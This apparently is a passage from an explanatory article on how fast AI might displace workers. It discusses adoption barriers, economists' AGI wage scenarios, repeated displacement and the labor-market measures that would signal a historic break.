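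Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, found that nearly two years of rapid progress in AI's capabilities brought only modest gains in its reliability, according to Tawil. Even if a system is right 99% of the time, someone may still have to check all of its work. AI has also done much worse on long projects than on single tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that take a person several days, and as of March 2026 the best system tested had matched human work on only about 4% of them.

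Neil Thompson, who studies automation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says on Goldman's podcast that AI must meet three conditions before it displaces a worker. It must be able to do the task when given all the information it needs. Someone must then give it that information, which in a doctor's office may mean access to private medical records. Finally, the system must cost less than the worker, and one that must almost never make a mistake can be expensive to build and run. A large hospital may find the investment worthwhile years before a small clinic does.

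The economists in the survey seem to expect slow adoption too. Overall, they forecast that workers will use generative AI in 10% of their working hours in 2030, rising to only 24% if AI surpasses people at most tasks by then. Many cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Differences between the AI scenarios account for only about 5% of the spread in their forecasts of economic growth for 2030. Nearly all of the rest is uncertainty and disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. This is some evidence against the view, defended by the economist Tom Cunningham, that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how good AI will become. But the scenarios are broad, and two people who both picture "rapid" progress may imagine AI with very different abilities.

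The transition to AI may be faster because AI removes some of the old causes of delay. Electrified factories needed new buildings, and preparing a telephone exchange for dial service took two or three years. A company whose staff already work on computers can give their tasks to an AI agent without rebuilding anything. Competition could also speed up the transition, because a new firm that starts with AI has no old routines to change. Tawil describes the fear that such firms will force established ones to lay off workers. AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it did not face this kind of competition when it ran manual exchanges.

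AI companies' revenue has grown steeply, which shows that firms are trying the technology but not that they have reorganized their work around it. Only 23% of American workplaces use AI in any regular part of their operations, according to Zhao.

Better AI can speed up displacement even if organizations change at the same pace. In Levy Yeyati's model, the peak rate of displacement is the share of jobs that AI eventually automates, multiplied by a quarter of the adoption speed. If AI eventually displaces 9% of workers, and adoption takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, displacement peaks at about 1% of workers a year. If more capable systems double the share to 18%, the peak doubles to 2%, as it would if firms adopted the original technology twice as fast. Displacement could therefore exceed the historical limits even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what limits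 adoption.

### When machines can do the next job too

In every successful past adjustment, workers moved to tasks that machines could not yet do. Hand spinners became weavers because looms still ran by hand, and young women who could not get switchboard jobs after dialing was automated became typists because typing still needed a person. The weavers prospered only until the power loom arrived. If AI becomes able to do the new jobs while displaced workers are still moving into them, slow automation gives those workers much less protection.

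The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine the extreme case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines master increasingly complex ones. In one scenario, task complexity has no upper limit, and enough very hard tasks always remain for people that wages can keep rising. In the others, machines master every human task within either 20 years or five. Wages in those scenarios rise at first, because cheap machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then collapse.

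*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the result of such a scenario, in which workers and machines are perfect substitutes after the collapse, wages equal the return on capital and the economy grows by 18% a year. In this model, high wages and low unemployment shortly before the collapse would not mean that workers were safe.

Pascual Restrepo, one of the economists behind the task model, reaches a less bleak conclusion about pay in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He also assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work. Pay then settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, which need not be low because computing power has other profitable uses. But labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing power grows. Suppose all workers together can do as much as 100 units of computing power. If the economy has 100 units,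 labor earns half of all income. If it has 9,900, workers can earn the same amount as before, but that is only 1% of the total.

The two models differ on how poor workers would be, but in both, moving to another occupation no longer helps. A typist who retrains as a nurse would face the same limit on her pay, and so would a 20-year-old choosing a first job. People entering the workforce would no longer be protected, as they were in earlier episodes.

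AI could cause high unemployment without automating every job. Suppose that machines take over each job after ten years on average, and that a displaced worker needs two years to find the next one. Workers would then spend two of every twelve years looking for work, so automation would keep about 17% of them unemployed at any time. If jobs lasted 33 years instead, the figure would be about 6%. In the earlier episodes, most displaced workers had to make one hard move. Repeated displacement could keep unemployment near the level Amodei warned of for as long as it continued, even if no single year had very large layoffs.

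The jobs that displaced workers move into can also survive automation but pay less. Thompson and David Autor distinguish between automating the expert part of a job and automating the rest. Satellite navigation replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, the hardest part of their job, so many more people could drive for a living and pay fell. Spell-checkers took over the easy part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders but raised the pay of those who could do the hard part. A displaced office worker is most likely to find an opening in a job whose expert part has been automated.

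Much depends on how many jobs remain in physical and personal work. Under rapid progress, economists in the survey expect care and service occupations to grow to 57% of the labor force by 2050, from the 48% they forecast for 2030 if AI develops as they expect. AI specialists expect less than 50% in 2050, and the public 42%. The economists' forecast is odd, because the rapid-progress scenario includes robots that can help in any home. Acemoglu regards a breakthrough that joins AI to robotics as the biggest uncertainty, since physical tasks make up about half of the work in the American economy. If robots stay clumsy, people who leave office jobs will have other work to move into, though often at lower pay.

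Early evidence suggests that displaced workers are moving into other jobs exposed to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that the job they find is also exposed to AI. Song and colleagues similarly find that people in shrinking, AI-exposed occupations mostly move to other shrinking ones. Neither result shows that AI has yet eliminated the jobs these workers moved into.

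### Rates that would mark a break

So far, AI's measured effect is much smaller than the forecasts. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimated in April that AI had reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year, after counting the jobs it helped create. Displacing 15 million workers in a decade would average 125,000 a month. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first is a net loss of jobs while the second counts everyone displaced. A technology that spreads along an S-curve also has little effect at the start. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies attributed only about 1,200 layoffs to AI in October 2026, and 208,000 since May 2023.

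National layoff figures would be a poor way to detect job losses from AI. If all of Goldman's 125,000 extra displaced workers a month were laid off, total monthly layoffs would rise from 1.6 million to a little over 1.7 million, or from 1.0% to 1.1% of workers, and ordinary fluctuations could hide that increase. Even the top of Amodei's range, 8.7% a year, would raise the monthly rate only to about 1.7%. The measures below would be more informative, though their thresholds are rough and based on the calculations above.

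| Measure | Past or present level | Level that would mark a break |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly decline of exposed occupations | 0.8% for routine jobs after 1979; 5.6% in the 25 hardest-hit occupations | More than 5%, in occupations that employ at least a tenth of all workers |
| Employment rate at ages 25 to 54 | Fell 0.16 points a year for men, 2000–2019 | A fall of 0.5 points a year for three years, without a recession |
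| Average time out of work after displacement | About 11 months, implied by Goldman's forecast | More than two years |
| Monthly layoff rate | 1.0% | Above 1.5% for a year while output grows |

The employment rate at ages 25 to 54 is more useful than participation among all adults, because an aging population hardly affects it.

Economists disagree about whether hiring or job loss would change first. In Briggs's 25 occupations, the yearly rate of people leaving their jobs rose in 19, by an average of 3.8 points, while hiring fell in 13, by an average of 0.7. Goldman therefore recommends watching layoffs. But routine jobs declined mainly because employers hired fewer people, and young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations has fallen the same way since 2022. Employers may respond to sudden, severe shocks with layoffs and to gradual ones by hiring less. If so, a shift from weak hiring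 to rising job losses among workers over 30 would be a sign that AI was displacing workers faster than usual.

None of these rates would show whether AI was automating the jobs that displaced workers move into. To find out, statisticians would have to track which occupations those workers enter and how long they stay. If a growing share lost a second job to AI within five years, or if pay fell in occupations such as nursing and construction even though employers there were still expanding, displaced workers would be losing the alternatives that past workers relied on. Statisticians could measure both using payroll and tax records, but the United States publishes no regular figures of this kind.
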